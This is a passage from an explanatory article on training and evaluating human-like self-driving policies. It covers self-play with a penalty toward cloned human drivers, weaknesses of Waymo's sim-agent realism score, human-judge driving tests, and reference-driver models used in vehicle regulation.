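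Cornelisse and colleagues rely much less on human data. They first clone human drivers from 30 minutes of recordings. The clone completes only 37 percent of test scenes without colliding or leaving the road. They then freeze the clone and train a new policy by *self-play*, in which copies of the policy drive all the cars in a simulated scene. The policy gets +1 for reaching its destination, −1 for colliding or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. It trains for the equivalent of about 63 years, which takes 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

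During self-play, the policy also pays a penalty for departing from the clone. If τ(a | o) is the probability that the clone takes action a after observation o, and π(a | o) is the same for the new policy, the penalty is

0.075 × Σ τ(a | o) log [τ(a | o) / π(a | o)]

averaged over the situations that the new policy gets into. The sum is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is zero when the two policies behave identically. Suppose the clone stops at a certain yellow light 60 percent of the time. A policy that stops half the time has a divergence of 0.02, while one that stops 1 percent of the time has a divergence of 2.1. The policy can therefore deviate a little almost for free, but has to gain a lot of reward to justify never doing what people usually do.

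The researchers tested the policies on 10,000 unseen scenes, in which all other road users followed recorded paths. SMART, the imitation model they used for comparison, had further training in simulation to keep it close to the recordings. The last column covers the 200 scenes where the recorded path crossed the most other paths.

| Policy | Human data | Collisions it caused | Left the road | Completed cleanly | Realism score | Collisions it caused, hardest scenes |
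|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | none | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% | 0.680 | 4.9% |
| Self-play with the penalty | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% | 0.725 | 2.6% |
| Imitation (SMART) | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% | 65.4% | 0.755 | 2.7% |

The human-data penalty made the policy drive less recklessly. Without it, the policy typically finished a scene in 3.8 seconds, swerving around other cars and squeezing through narrow gaps. With it, the policy took 6.4 seconds, left more space and gave way at junctions. Its collisions were also milder. Cornelisse and colleagues measure severity by how much the impact changes the car's speed, and consider the risk of serious injury much higher when the change exceeds 15 mph. Self-play alone caused about 50 such collisions in 10,000 scenes, compared with about one when the penalty was added.

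This suggests that ordinary human driving can teach a policy something about avoiding severe crashes, even if the recordings contain none. A driver who leaves larger gaps has fewer emergencies. The result doesn't show that the policy reacts well in an emergency, because half an hour of driving teaches the clone little or nothing about emergencies.

Two other results in the table are less favourable. The penalty did not increase the share of scenes that the policy completed cleanly, because the policy left the road more often. Some of these departures may accurately copy human behaviour or reflect faults in the maps, since replays of the recorded drives also register as leaving the road in about 0.8 percent of scenes. The advantage over imitation also largely disappears in the hardest scenes. Cornelisse and colleagues write that the margins hold there, but with 30 minutes of human data the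 policy caused collisions about as often as SMART.

Training on 30 hours of human data instead of 30 minutes changed little in the main test. The policy caused collisions in 0.8 percent of scenes, and its realism score did not improve. The researchers suspect that the clone itself is the limiting factor.

They also had to choose whose driving to copy. Each scene records many vehicles, but they used only the one carrying the sensors, so the "human" in this experiment is always one of Waymo's expert test drivers. They chose this vehicle because its path was recorded most accurately and because they had no assurance that the surrounding drivers were any good.

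### Traffic that cannot react

The 0.7 percent figure comes from traffic that could not react to the policy. Suppose a driver in the recording waited at a junction for the original car to pass and then pulled out. If the policy arrives two seconds later than the original car, the other car still pulls out at the recorded time, straight in front of it, though a real driver would probably have waited.

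This means a policy scores better on the test partly by resembling the original driver. The other drivers left gaps where and when that person needed them, so a policy with similar timing finds the road clear. An equally safe policy that drives faster or slower meets cars that don't react to it. Using human data brought the policy's timing much closer to the original driver's, cutting its typical distance ahead of or behind that driver from 13.3 metres to 5.6. The closer timing alone could explain some of the reduction in collisions.

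The rule for assigning blame can also be too lenient. A collision counts against the policy only if the other vehicle is in front of it and the policy is moving towards it. This is fair when a replayed car runs into the back of a policy that braked sensibly. But the collision also isn't counted if the policy cuts in sharply and the car behind hits it.

Cornelisse and colleagues ran a second test on the hardest scenes, in which other cars followed simple rules and could brake to keep a safe gap. The policy trained by self-play alone caused collisions in 3.8 percent of scenes, down from 4.9 percent in the first test. The policy with 30 minutes of human data caused them in 2.8 percent, and the one with three hours in 3.6 percent. The benefit of human data seems smaller when other cars can react, but these cars still differ from human drivers because they keep to the centre of their lanes and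 never wave anyone through or sound the horn.

The scenes last nine seconds, too short to show whether the policy behaves like a different person at every junction. The policy also receives exact positions from the dataset instead of camera images, so it can't overlook a cyclist in the rain. The researchers leave open whether the results would hold on real roads.

### What developers add to imitation now

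Developers increasingly use *end-to-end* models, in which one network turns camera images into a planned path. Most first train the model to imitate human drivers, and many then train it further with a different objective. Gao and colleagues name AutoVLA and Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1 as models that receive rewards based on written rules for scoring a path. For these models, people have again defined good driving separately from the recordings of human driving. However, most of this further training uses situations that human drivers reached, so it does not necessarily teach the model to recover from its own mistakes.

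*Behavior-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Credit Assignment for High-Performance Control* (Ju, Tauberschmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated racing driver trained by researchers who work for or with the carmaker Porsche. Engineers want to use it to test changes to a car's suspension or aerodynamics, so it has to respond to those changes as a professional would. A policy that is faster because it exploits a quirk of the simulator would be useless to them. Training maximises performance while keeping a score for resemblance to professional drivers above a set minimum, and automatically adjusts the weight on imitation to do so. The minimum is an explicit tolerance, one of the choices that "exactly like a human" leaves open. The researchers report competitive lap times and a closer match to the professionals than other methods achieved, though the simulated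 driver is alone on the track and doesn't have to coordinate with anyone.

Gao and colleagues took the lane-keeping model from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that people use on public roads, and trained it to turn at junctions, which its developers had not designed it to do. They changed only 5 percent of its parameters. At first, the model passed 19 percent of the turns in one simulator. Further training on driving logs raised this to 51 percent, and DAgger raised it to 76 percent. In the two simulators that they did not use for training, the pass rate rose from 11 to 56 percent and from 3 to 47 percent.

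They also trained the model to recover after being pushed off its line, a remedy much like ChauffeurNet's altered recordings. The model learned to recover from 23 of 27 such pushes, compared with 14 for a version that had the same amount of extra training without them. But it did not pass more turns in normal driving in any of the three simulators. Practising recovery from errors that engineers choose may not help much with the errors a policy makes by itself.

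## Measuring human-likeness with statistics and with human judges

A policy can complete every turn and avoid every collision while driving nothing like a person. Researchers measure human-likeness either by computing how well simulated driving matches the statistics of recorded human driving, or by asking people to guess whether a person or a machine is driving.

### How the realism score works

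The realism scores in the self-play experiment come from the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public competition to simulate realistic traffic (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, 2023). Entrants receive a map and about one second of recorded traffic, and simulate what every car, cyclist and pedestrian does over the next eight seconds. They produce 32 of these simulated futures, or *rollouts*, for each scene. A scene has up to 128 road users, including the self-driving car that made the recording. The rules require the simulation to update all of them ten times a second in response to one another.

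The organisers then estimate how probable the recorded future was, according to the simulation. They can't do this for a whole scene at once, because 32 rollouts cover only a tiny fraction of what could happen. Instead, they describe each road user's driving by nine features:

- speed, acceleration, rate of turning, and how fast that rate changes
- distance to the nearest object, time until it would hit the vehicle ahead, and whether it collides with anything
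- distance to the edge of the road, and whether it leaves the road

The 2025 edition added a tenth, whether a vehicle runs a red light.

For a feature such as speed, the evaluation pools the values from all 32 rollouts and all 80 time steps, which gives 2,560 values per road user. It sorts them into bins to make a histogram, and the share of values in each bin serves as that bin's probability. If pₜ is the probability of the bin that contains the recorded speed at time t, the score for speed is

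m = exp[(1/T) Σ log pₜ]

where T is the number of time steps. This is the geometric mean of the probabilities, so a few very improbable moments lower it a lot. Collisions and road departures are simpler, because each rollout either contains one or doesn't. Finally, the evaluation takes a weighted average of the feature scores, and averages the result over about 44,500 test scenes.

Suppose a recorded driver spends four seconds at 50 km/h and then four at 30 km/h. If all 32 rollouts repeat this exactly, half of the speed values fall in one bin and half in another. Every recorded moment then has a probability of 0.5, so a perfect copy scores 0.5 on speed. If the simulated driver instead stays at 50 km/h in every rollout, the first four seconds have a probability of almost 1 and the last four a probability close to zero. The evaluation adds 0.1 to the count in every bin to avoid an exact zero,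 and with ten bins the score is about 0.006.

Confident mistakes lower a model's score so much that it does better by predicting a range of futures. Montali and colleagues found that a model scored 11 percent higher when it produced 32 different futures than when it repeated its single most likely one.

### The scores so far

Scores can be compared only if they were calculated under the same version of the rules. Qian, Xiu and Tian (2023), in *The 2nd Place Solution for 2023 Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, reported a score of 0.4697 for their entry. That December, the organisers corrected how they calculate collisions and road departures, and the same entry's score rose to 0.608.

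The 2025 leaderboard is current. Waymo is not holding formal challenges in 2026, but researchers can still submit entries, according to its *Challenges*. Wizwand's *Motion Simulation on Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge 2025*, a third-party tracker, ranks the model SMART-R1 first with 0.7858. The next two entries are within 0.001 of that score, and all fourteen results are between 0.769 and 0.786. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), which introduced SMART-R1, also reports the top overall score for the model. A separate list on the same site, Wizwand's *Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, has a best result of 0.7865.

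For comparison, *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) gives the 2025 score for traffic in which everyone keeps a constant speed and heading. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) used the 2024 edition to test SUMO, a traffic simulator that follows hand-written rules.

| Simulated traffic | Edition | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Random positions | 2023, corrected | 0.155 |
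| Constant speed and heading | 2023, corrected | 0.287 |
| Best entry (MVTE) | 2023, corrected | 0.645 |
| The recordings, replayed | 2023, corrected | 0.722 |
| Hand-written rules (SUMO) | 2024 | 0.653 |
| Constant speed and heading | 2025 | 0.399 |
| Best entry on the tracker's 2025 list (SMART-R1) | 2025 | 0.786 |

Most of the leading entries are imitation models, as was the highest scorer in the experiment by Cornelisse and colleagues.

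A high score does not always mean that the simulated drivers react well to one another. In 2023, a baseline model that Waymo researchers built scored 0.575 when it replanned twice a second, but only 0.338 when it replanned ten times a second. Montali and colleagues report that models trained in open loop generally had to replan less often to score well. This is probably the compounding error described earlier, since each new plan starts from the model's own mistakes. Several entries broke the rule requiring updates ten times a second, and the organisers had to check compliance by reading each team's report.

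Researchers have also begun to train on the score directly. *RLFTSim* (2026) uses it as a reward for reinforcement learning. This should produce more realistic traffic if the score measures realism well, but the model can also learn to exploit any flaw in the score.

### A faultless driver gets a lower score

Cornelisse looked for such flaws by scoring drivers whose quality she already knew. She first removed every scene with a collision or a road departure. On the remaining scenes, the recorded human driving scored 0.820 and a random policy scored 0.454. The usable range is therefore much narrower than zero to one, and a score of 0.6 is only 40 percent of the way from random to human.

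The bottom of the range also depends on how the random entry is defined. In the 2023 results, that entry puts every road user at almost the same point, so they all collide. This helps explain its much lower score of 0.155.

Cornelisse then used 5,000 random training scenes, without cleaning them, to compare a driver that repeats the recorded paths exactly with the error-free driver mentioned at the beginning. She created the error-free driver by deleting every collision and road departure from the same record, and it scored 0.72, far below the other driver. Cornelisse points out that it would have ranked 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard at the time, although that compares a score on training scenes with scores on test scenes.

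The faultless driver loses points because, in Cornelisse's sample, 4.2 percent of recorded paths include a collision and 16.3 percent leave the road. She attributes these events to labelling errors, since the dataset consists of normal driving.

For collisions, she is almost certainly right. At 30 miles per hour, a car covers 0.067 miles in eight seconds. At the 2024 rate of police-reported crashes, its chance of crashing over that distance is about 1 in 4.5 million. The recorded rate is nearly 200,000 times higher, and unreported scrapes can't account for a difference that large. More likely, the boxes that represent two nearby vehicles sometimes overlap when the vehicles do not touch.

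The explanation is less certain for road departures. Replays of Waymo's own cars, whose positions are the most accurate, leave the road in only about 0.8 percent of scenes, so poor tracking of other road users probably explains much of the 16.3 percent. But people sometimes clip a kerb or turn into a driveway that is missing from the map.

These error rates may not explain the whole drop. Collisions and road departures each make up a quarter of the score. If every mismatch removed the full quarter, the faultless driver would lose about 0.05 points, which is half the difference between 0.82 and 0.72. The two figures come from different sets of scenes, which may explain some of the rest.

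### Why the score behaves this way

Part of the problem is how the score is weighted. In 2023 the organisers gave collisions and road departures double weight to promote safety. In the version Cornelisse analysed, these two make up half the score, and the four movement features together make up a fifth. When Cornelisse added one artificial collision to each of 32 perfect copies of the human drive, the score fell from 0.82 to 0.57, although the driving was otherwise unchanged.

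The score also ignores how often a car collides within a rollout, and how badly. When Cornelisse put a collision at every time step of one rollout and left the other 31 unchanged, the score barely changed. A car that scrapes a mirror once in every rollout therefore scores much worse than one that keeps hitting other vehicles for eight seconds in a single rollout.

The histogram also discards timing, because it pools all the time steps. In the example above, a simulated driver that does 30 km/h first and 50 km/h afterwards gets the same speed score as a perfect copy. If the recorded driver slowed down for a crossing, the simulated driver speeds up on reaching it. Other features, such as acceleration, may register the difference, but they discard timing too. In a more extreme case from Cornelisse, a policy that collides at every time step can outscore one that never collides if the recording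 contains one mislabelled collision.

Montali and colleagues deliberately ignored timing so that simulated drivers could behave like the recorded ones without doing everything at the same instant. This is reasonable for a driver who brakes for a yellow light half a second later than the person in the recording, since many people would. A measure that allowed a shift of about a second, but not a complete change of order, would keep most of this flexibility.

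The last cause, that each scene has only one recorded future, is harder to fix. Waymo acknowledges this limit on the challenge's home page, *Sim Agents*. If 60 percent of people would stop at a certain light, the recording shows only one person, who either stopped or didn't. Cornelisse objects that the score penalises reasonable alternatives to what that person did.

Averaging over many scenes could solve this problem, but it depends on the kind of average. Suppose there are many scenes like this one, and the evaluation treats stopping as a yes-or-no feature, as it treats collisions. A policy that stops with probability q gives the recorded choice a probability of q in 60 percent of scenes and 1 − q in the rest. If the evaluation averaged the logarithms of these probabilities, the best value of q would be 0.6, the human one. But the published formula averages the probabilities themselves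 over scenes:

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q)

This score is highest when q is 1. A policy that always stops scores 0.60, and one that stops as often as people do scores 0.52. For events that either happen or don't, the benchmark therefore rewards always doing the more common thing, which conflicts with its stated aim of matching the full range of human behaviour.

The same arithmetic makes Cornelisse's result look a little less worrying. Reproducing the recorded collisions raises her first driver's score because it has them in exactly the right scenes. A model in the competition doesn't have that information. If 1 percent of recordings contained a collision and nothing in the first second predicted it, a model that never collided would average 0.99 on that feature, while a model that collided in a random 1 percent of rollouts would average about 0.98. Copying the errors raises the score only if the model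 can predict them, for instance when two parked cars already overlap at the start.

The evaluation also has smaller problems. Cornelisse shows that the bins are not smoothed, so a tiny change in distance can cause a large jump in the score. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) points out that the official evaluation covers only some road users, favouring those with long, complete tracks, and proposes extra measures for all moving road users. However, including more road users would bring in worse data. Cornelisse's error rates cover only the selected ones, and she expects more false collisions among the rest.

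### A benchmark for simulated traffic

The main reply to this critique is that Waymo built the benchmark to judge the simulated traffic around a self-driving car, not the car itself. Replayed cars can't react, so they seem far more aggressive than real drivers, while cars that follow simple rules accommodate almost anything. Montali and colleagues wanted something in between. They argue that a simulator without collisions leaves out distracted drivers, and that a bad driving policy *should* sometimes crash into simulated traffic. Human faults are useful for this purpose, so a faultless driver should lose points in this kind of test.

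Cornelisse accepts that the organisers never presented the benchmark as a test of cars for real roads, and she credits it with treating driving as an interaction between many road users. But she thinks most of the flaws matter in simulation too. Engineers need to know why simulated traffic is unrealistic, and a single number that mixes ordinary driving with failures makes the cause hard to identify.

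The reply also covers only faults that human drivers really have, such as distraction, and not simulated cars driving through each other because of a labelling error. Real collisions are scarce in the data, and Montali and colleagues suggest adding more close calls and crashes, either from real driving or by generating dangerous starting conditions.

An engineer who wanted to use the score for a deployable car could follow Cornelisse's suggestion and separate safety from human-likeness. Avoiding collisions and staying on the road would be strict requirements, and the likeness measure would cover only the rest of the car's driving. The measure would also account for timing and for how drivers coordinate, such as which gaps they accept and when they yield, though someone would still have to choose the tolerance.

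### Guessing who is driving

Human judges do not need a list of features. The largest of these experiments, Stanton and Eriksson's *Turing in the driver's seat*, showed 60 video clips of lane changes to 769 people in an online survey. In some clips Autopilot software changed lanes, and in others a person did. Across more than 34,000 answers, the two kinds of lane change were virtually indistinguishable from behind.

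With so many answers, even a small ability to tell them apart should have shown up. If the answers were independent, the margin of error on the overall hit rate would be about half a percentage point. They were not fully independent, because each person judged about 44 clips on average, and all the answers concern the same set of 60. The result is good evidence about those lane changes, weaker evidence about lane changes in general, and no evidence about junctions.

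Although the software blended in, Stanton and Eriksson recommend that automated vehicles display their status to everyone around them, since other drivers may need to know it to anticipate what the car will do. This conflicts with Cornelisse's view that blending in helps a car coordinate with people. Both could be right if automated cars look human in routine manoeuvres but behave differently in unusual ones. A driver who had mistaken the car in front for a human-driven one would then be badly prepared for the unusual manoeuvres.

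Passengers seem to notice more than people watching clips. Liu, Wu and colleagues took 69 people for rides on real roads, with either a person or an AI system driving, and asked how human the driver seemed. The average rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.46 for the human driver and 0.33 for the AI. The researchers concluded that the AI had failed the test.

The human driver did not score very well either, averaging just below the middle of the scale. The passengers knew that a machine might be driving, which may have made them suspicious of ordinary human driving. A test that recorded only how often the AI passed as human would leave out the human driver's score, which is needed to interpret the AI's 0.33.

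The ratings also put a lower bound on how different the rides were. On a scale from 0 to 1, two drivers' average ratings can differ by at most the total variation distance between the experiences they give their passengers. Ignoring sampling error, that distance was therefore at least 0.13 here. It could be much larger, because passengers miss things and disagree about what they notice.

Other experiments let the judge interact with the car, as in the simulated left turn described earlier. *Interactive Driving Turing Test with Think-Aloud Protocol* describes a simulator test with three motorway scenarios. In each, either a hidden person or a computer model of a driver controlled the other car. The researchers told participants that computers controlled all the cars, and asked them to rate and describe how each one behaved. Participants could repeat a scenario up to three times and try something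 different each time, perhaps pushing into a gap to see whether the other car would give way. This makes the test harder to pass than one in which judges only watch a clip, and the descriptions can help engineers identify which behaviour revealed the model.

The same European project, i4Driving, has also tested people who only watch the driving. Digital Mobility Lab's *Can observers tell human driving from modelled driving?* (2025) describes a session in Linköping, Sweden, in which observers tried to tell real driving traces from simulated ones.

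Asking other drivers what the encounter was like may be more useful than having them guess who was driving. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025) had people merge onto a motorway in a simulator alongside an automated car. The researchers recorded how safe people felt, how aggressive or predictable the other car seemed, how much effort the merge took, and whether it succeeded. They took the same measurements when two people merged alongside each other, as a baseline for comparison. They report that using all four measures can reveal important differences in drivers' experiences.

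### What the score and the judges each miss

The realism score can detect differences that no passenger would feel. The test scenes add up to about 99 hours of traffic, and a policy that keeps slightly longer gaps than people do consistently loses points, even if each gap looks normal. People are better at noticing order and purpose. A passenger will find it odd if the car slows down after a crossing instead of before it, but the pooled speed histogram is the same in both cases.

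Both methods would probably miss the policy that tosses a coin at every yellow light. An eight-second scene rarely contains more than one light, and a passenger on a short ride might pass only two or three.

Judges can also respond to things unrelated to the policy. A passenger may recognise the car from the sound of its motor or the feel of its brakes. If so, a policy that drives exactly like a human could fail the test, and changing the brakes could make it pass. The realism score avoids this by using only positions and headings, but it also ignores everything else that people react to, such as indicators and the horn.

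Both methods are nearly useless for detecting rare dangers. Suppose a simulated car crashes in one of every thousand rollouts. At 30 miles per hour, that is a crash every 67 miles. Collisions make up a quarter of the score, but this car would score only about 0.00025 points lower than one that never crashes, which is less than half the gap between the first two entries on the leaderboard.

Passengers are also unlikely to discover that a car crashes too often. Suppose 69 people each rode ten miles in a car that crashed ten times as often as human drivers do. The chance that any of them would be in a police-reported crash is about 2 percent. They might notice some near misses, if the car had any and they were watching the road. Interactive tests are usually even shorter. Scarì and colleagues describe one of the most comprehensive earlier studies, in which 24 people each met the automated car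 three times. Even if all 72 encounters had gone perfectly, the car's true failure rate could still be as high as 4 percent by the rule of three.

Waymo's benchmark doesn't include the child who runs out from behind a van, because its rules leave out any road user who enters the scene after the simulation starts. Teams entering the benchmark can't know about these road users. Montali and colleagues acknowledge that a driving policy must be careful around places where somebody could emerge, and said they planned to include new arrivals in a later edition, but the current page still excludes them. An experimenter could stage the event for a human judge with a dummy, but the useful result would be whether the car stops in time, and checking that doesn't require a judge of human-likeness.

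### The style that passengers prefer

A car that passed both tests might still disappoint its passengers. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu et al., 2017) compared how people drove with how they wanted an automated car to drive. People tended to prefer a car that drove more defensively than they did, though they believed the style they chose was their own. Their preferences also depended on the situation.

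This complicates the choice of whose driving counts. Someone who asks for a car that "drives like me" could mean the way they drive or the way they think they drive. Recordings capture only how they actually drive. A car trained on its owner's recordings could match their driving exactly, and the owner might still complain that it drives too aggressively and is nothing like them.

Science 2.0's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) describes another experiment, which compared human-like driving with a style designed for a machine. In it, 43 people rode in automated pods around a warehouse laid out like a town centre. For half of them, the pod imitated an average human driver, stopping at every junction and edging forward as if to look round the corner. For the other half, it relied on its sensors and on signals from other vehicles, and went straight through whenever the way was clear. Each person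 made four journeys and rated how much they trusted the pod.

Trust was only marginally higher for the machine-like style, and the gap narrowed over the four journeys as trust in both styles grew. With about 21 people in each group, the comparison could reliably detect only a large difference, of roughly 0.9 standard deviations or more, so the result doesn't show that style hardly matters. It also doesn't test Basu and colleagues' finding, because each person experienced only one style and the report doesn't compare it with their own driving.

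The passengers' comments are more informative than the ratings. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, they preferred the machine's gradual changes of speed to the human habit of braking at the start of a manoeuvre. Some found the imitation pointless. One passenger, quoted by the University of Warwick, expected a pod with sensors on all sides to detect at once whether the way was clear, and "not need to edge out". Another found the human-like pod unnatural because it behaved like a human driver. But the machine-like pod also confused passengers by sometimes stopping for a vehicle they couldn't yet see.

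People edge forward at a junction because they can't see round the corner. If a self-driving car can already detect what is coming, copying the movement is useful only as a signal to passengers and other drivers of what the car is about to do. An engineer could keep the human habits that serve as signals and drop those that only make up for limited eyesight, but recordings of human driving don't separate the two purposes, and some habits, such as edging forward, serve both.

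## Computer models of how a human would have reacted

Engineers often have no recording of how a human driver handled the emergency they want to study. One solution is a *reference driver*, a computer model of how a human responds to a conflict, which they run in a simulation of the events that the automated car faced. If the model avoids a collision that the car had, the car did worse than the modelled human. The model can serve as the oracle that black-box tests otherwise lack. But the engineers have to trust the model, and two models of the same kind of driver can produce opposite results.

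### Two model drivers and one cut-in

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the conditions for approving automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car at up to 130 km/h on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. These systems must not cause any reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision. To help decide which collisions are preventable, an annex offers two models of a "competent and careful" driver, the legal term for a good driver rather than an average one. If the model driver would also have crashed, the collision counts as unpreventable.

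| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| What it responds to | The other car's centre moves more than 0.375 m from the middle of its lane | The other car is moving across and the gap is shorter than a safe distance |
| Time to perceive the risk | 0.4 s | None |
| Delay before braking starts | 0.75 s | 0.75 s |
| Strongest braking | 7.6 m/s² | 6 m/s² |
| Gentler braking for smaller risks | No | Yes, up to 4 m/s² |

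Neither model can steer out of trouble. The first also brakes only if the cars would collide within two seconds at their current speeds.

Suppose the automated car is travelling at 90 km/h and a car in the next lane at 54 km/h, so the gap closes by 10 metres every second. The slower car cuts in, moving sideways at a steady 1.5 metres per second. It is 20 metres ahead when its centre is 0.375 metres from the middle of its original lane.

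The simulated driver in the first model takes 1.15 seconds to perceive the risk and start braking, and by then the gap is down to 8.5 metres. The braking takes 0.6 seconds to reach full strength, so the driver needs about 9.5 metres to slow to the other car's speed. The driver therefore hits the other car at a relative speed of about 14 km/h, and the collision counts as unpreventable under this model.

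The second model has no separate perception time and responds as soon as the other car starts to move across. It starts braking 0.65 seconds before the first model does, with 15 metres left. Even comfortable braking at 4 m/s² needs about 14 metres, so it avoids the collision, and the same cut-in counts as preventable under this model.

The annex offers the models only as guidance, and a rule in the main text settles this case without either of them. It applies when the tyre of the car cutting in is 0.3 metres over the lane marking. If the other car keeps its speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the automated car must avoid a collision whenever the time left before impact is more than

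v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v is the difference in speed. In the example this comes to 1.18 seconds. With lanes 3.5 metres wide and cars 1.8 metres wide, about 1.5 seconds are left, so the automated car has to avoid a collision that the first model driver would have had.

### The model drivers against real ones

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, compared both models with human drivers in 38 real cut-ins. The recordings came from an American study that put cameras and radar in the cars of more than 3,000 volunteers. In each recording, the driver braked and narrowly avoided a crash. The researchers removed the driver's braking, kept the car at a constant speed until a model triggered braking, and then let the model control the car. Without any braking, 24 of the 38 cut-ins ended in a crash.

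The first model braked later than the human in 27 of the 34 events where it braked, typically by half a second. It crashed in three events, all of which involved the other car moving sideways quickly. The model brakes a fixed time after the other car reaches a fixed position, however urgent the situation is. The second model never crashed, but it braked before the human in 28 of 38 events, typically by 0.7 seconds. In five events it was more than two seconds early, and in one it responded to a car still two lanes away.

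If the driver model crashes too easily, regulators would excuse an automated car for collisions that a good driver would have avoided. If the model brakes at every slight movement in the next lane, it could avoid collisions that no human would have avoided, and approval would then require more of the car than the regulation is meant to require.

The human drivers avoided every crash partly because the researchers had selected near-crashes, but only three of the 685 original events were crashes, so leaving those out probably made little difference. Two thirds of the drivers were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues think the group was of average carefulness or below. If so, a careful driver should have braked earlier than they did, which makes the first model's delay look worse. The number of crashes is weaker evidence than the delay, because three out of 24 is consistent with a true rate anywhere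 between about 3 and 32 percent.

### A safe distance instead of a model of a person

In 2017 Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), which does not try to describe people. It lays down rules for the car, chosen so that a car that follows them never causes a collision. One rule sets the minimum distance to the vehicle in front:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − w² / 2B

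Here v is the speed of the car behind and w is the speed of the car in front. The car behind takes time ρ to respond, during which it might accelerate at up to a, and then brakes at b or harder. The car in front brakes at B at most. The first three terms add up to the distance the car behind needs to stop, and the last is the distance the car in front travels before stopping. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

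The formula is precise, but somebody has to choose the numbers. For example, suppose two cars are travelling at 90 km/h, with a response time of 0.75 seconds, no acceleration, and braking at up to 7 m/s² by the car in front. The minimum distance between them is 26 metres if the car behind has guaranteed braking of at least 6 m/s², but 52 metres if the guaranteed minimum is 4 m/s².

With no acceleration, the RSS formula is the same as one the second UN model uses to determine how hard to brake, but different evidence would show each to be wrong. If most people follow at 20 metres, a model of a typical driver that keeps 52 metres is inaccurate, but a rule that requires 52 metres may still be a good rule. RSS is a specification in the full sense, but it does not determine whether a human would have avoided a particular crash.

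### Response time from surprise

People react faster when a conflict escalates faster, and Olleja and colleagues attribute the first UN model's failures largely to the omission of this effect. Waymo uses a model that does include it, called NIEON, short for "Non-Impaired driver with Eyes ON the conflict". It represents a driver who is sober, alert and already looking at the danger.

The main difficulty is deciding when to start timing the driver's reaction. If an oncoming car drifts slowly towards the centre line, it isn't obvious when a driver should react. NIEON starts from what the driver expects, for example that the oncoming car will stay in its lane, and begins timing when events first contradict that expectation. The modelled driver responds quickly to a car that swerves across the line, because convincing evidence appears almost at once, and later to a slow drift, because the evidence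 takes longer to build up.

In 2022 Waymo researchers ran both NIEON and Waymo's own system through simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. They reported that the modelled human would have prevented more than half of the crashes and that Waymo's system would have prevented more. Comparing the system with the original drivers would have been too easy a test, because all of them had crashed, whereas NIEON models an attentive driver. However, Waymo tested its own product against its own model, and such reconstructions have to fill in details that nobody recorded.

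### How the 2026 reference driver works

NIEON mainly predicts when a driver will respond. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) also models what the driver does next and how they change their mind. Active inference is a neuroscience theory that people act to avoid surprise, which includes anything they strongly prefer not to experience, such as a collision. The model updates every 0.2 seconds.

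The model starts from the angle that the other vehicle takes up in the driver's view and how fast this angle grows, which is called *looming*, because people do not perceive distance and speed directly. The driver does not notice growth slower than 0.00215 radians per second. For a car 1.72 metres wide, the driver therefore notices the gap closing only when it closes faster than about 3 m/s at 50 metres, or about 0.8 m/s at 25 metres.

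The model then predicts 75 possible paths for the other vehicle over the next six seconds. It favours paths that obey the rules of the road, because a driver who allowed for every physically possible path would brake for every vehicle in the next lane. Once the other vehicle breaks a rule, the model stops favouring lawful paths for it.

Next, the model checks how well the driver's current plan suits these predictions. The shortfall from the best possible outcome is the surprise, ε, and it accumulates from step to step:

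Eₜ = Eₜ₋₁ + λεₜ

The constant λ determines how quickly surprise builds up. The driver continues with the current plan until E reaches 1, then reconsiders. E reaches 1 after two seconds if each step adds 0.1, and after 0.4 seconds if each step adds 0.5.

When E reaches 1, the driver makes a new plan. The model tries 100 sequences of steering and acceleration, then searches around the best of them, and repeats this up to ten times. It weighs the risk and severity of a collision against leaving the lane, losing speed and braking or steering harshly. Schumann and colleagues deliberately made the search too short to find the best escape every time, since people under time pressure do not always find it either. If the new plan does not resolve the danger, surprise builds up again and the driver replans.

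Finally, the driver takes 0.2 seconds to move a foot from one pedal to the other. In one simulation the driver follows another car at 54 km/h with a gap of 1.5 seconds, and the car in front brakes. The driver needs 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking, another 0.6 to accumulate enough surprise, and 0.2 to change pedals, so the driver's car starts to slow after 1.4 seconds.

### How closely it matches people

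The model has 26 main parameters. Schumann and colleagues took twelve from earlier research and tuned thirteen by hand until the results resembled human behaviour in two scenarios. With so many adjustable parameters, a good match in those two scenarios is only modest evidence that the model is right. A third scenario, which they did not use for tuning, is a better test.

In the first scenario, a car in front brakes suddenly. In 896 simulations, the modelled driver took longer to respond when the gap was longer, and braked harder when a collision was closer, much as people did in earlier studies. The model also predicts when drivers will swerve instead of braking, but there is too little human data to check this in detail. The modelled driver collided only when the gap was half a second, and the earlier studies do not cover gaps that short.

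The second scenario comes from a British driving simulator, where an oncoming car crossed into the participant's lane. When it crossed at a steep angle, most people escaped by steering towards the lane it had left. When it crossed at a shallow angle and came only partly into their lane, they steered towards the shoulder. At an angle in between, it headed straight for them, and most people crashed. The model reproduced all three results, crashing in 82 percent of the in-between cases. Its typical response times were close to the human ones overall, but in the shallow case it usually steered at least half a second too late.

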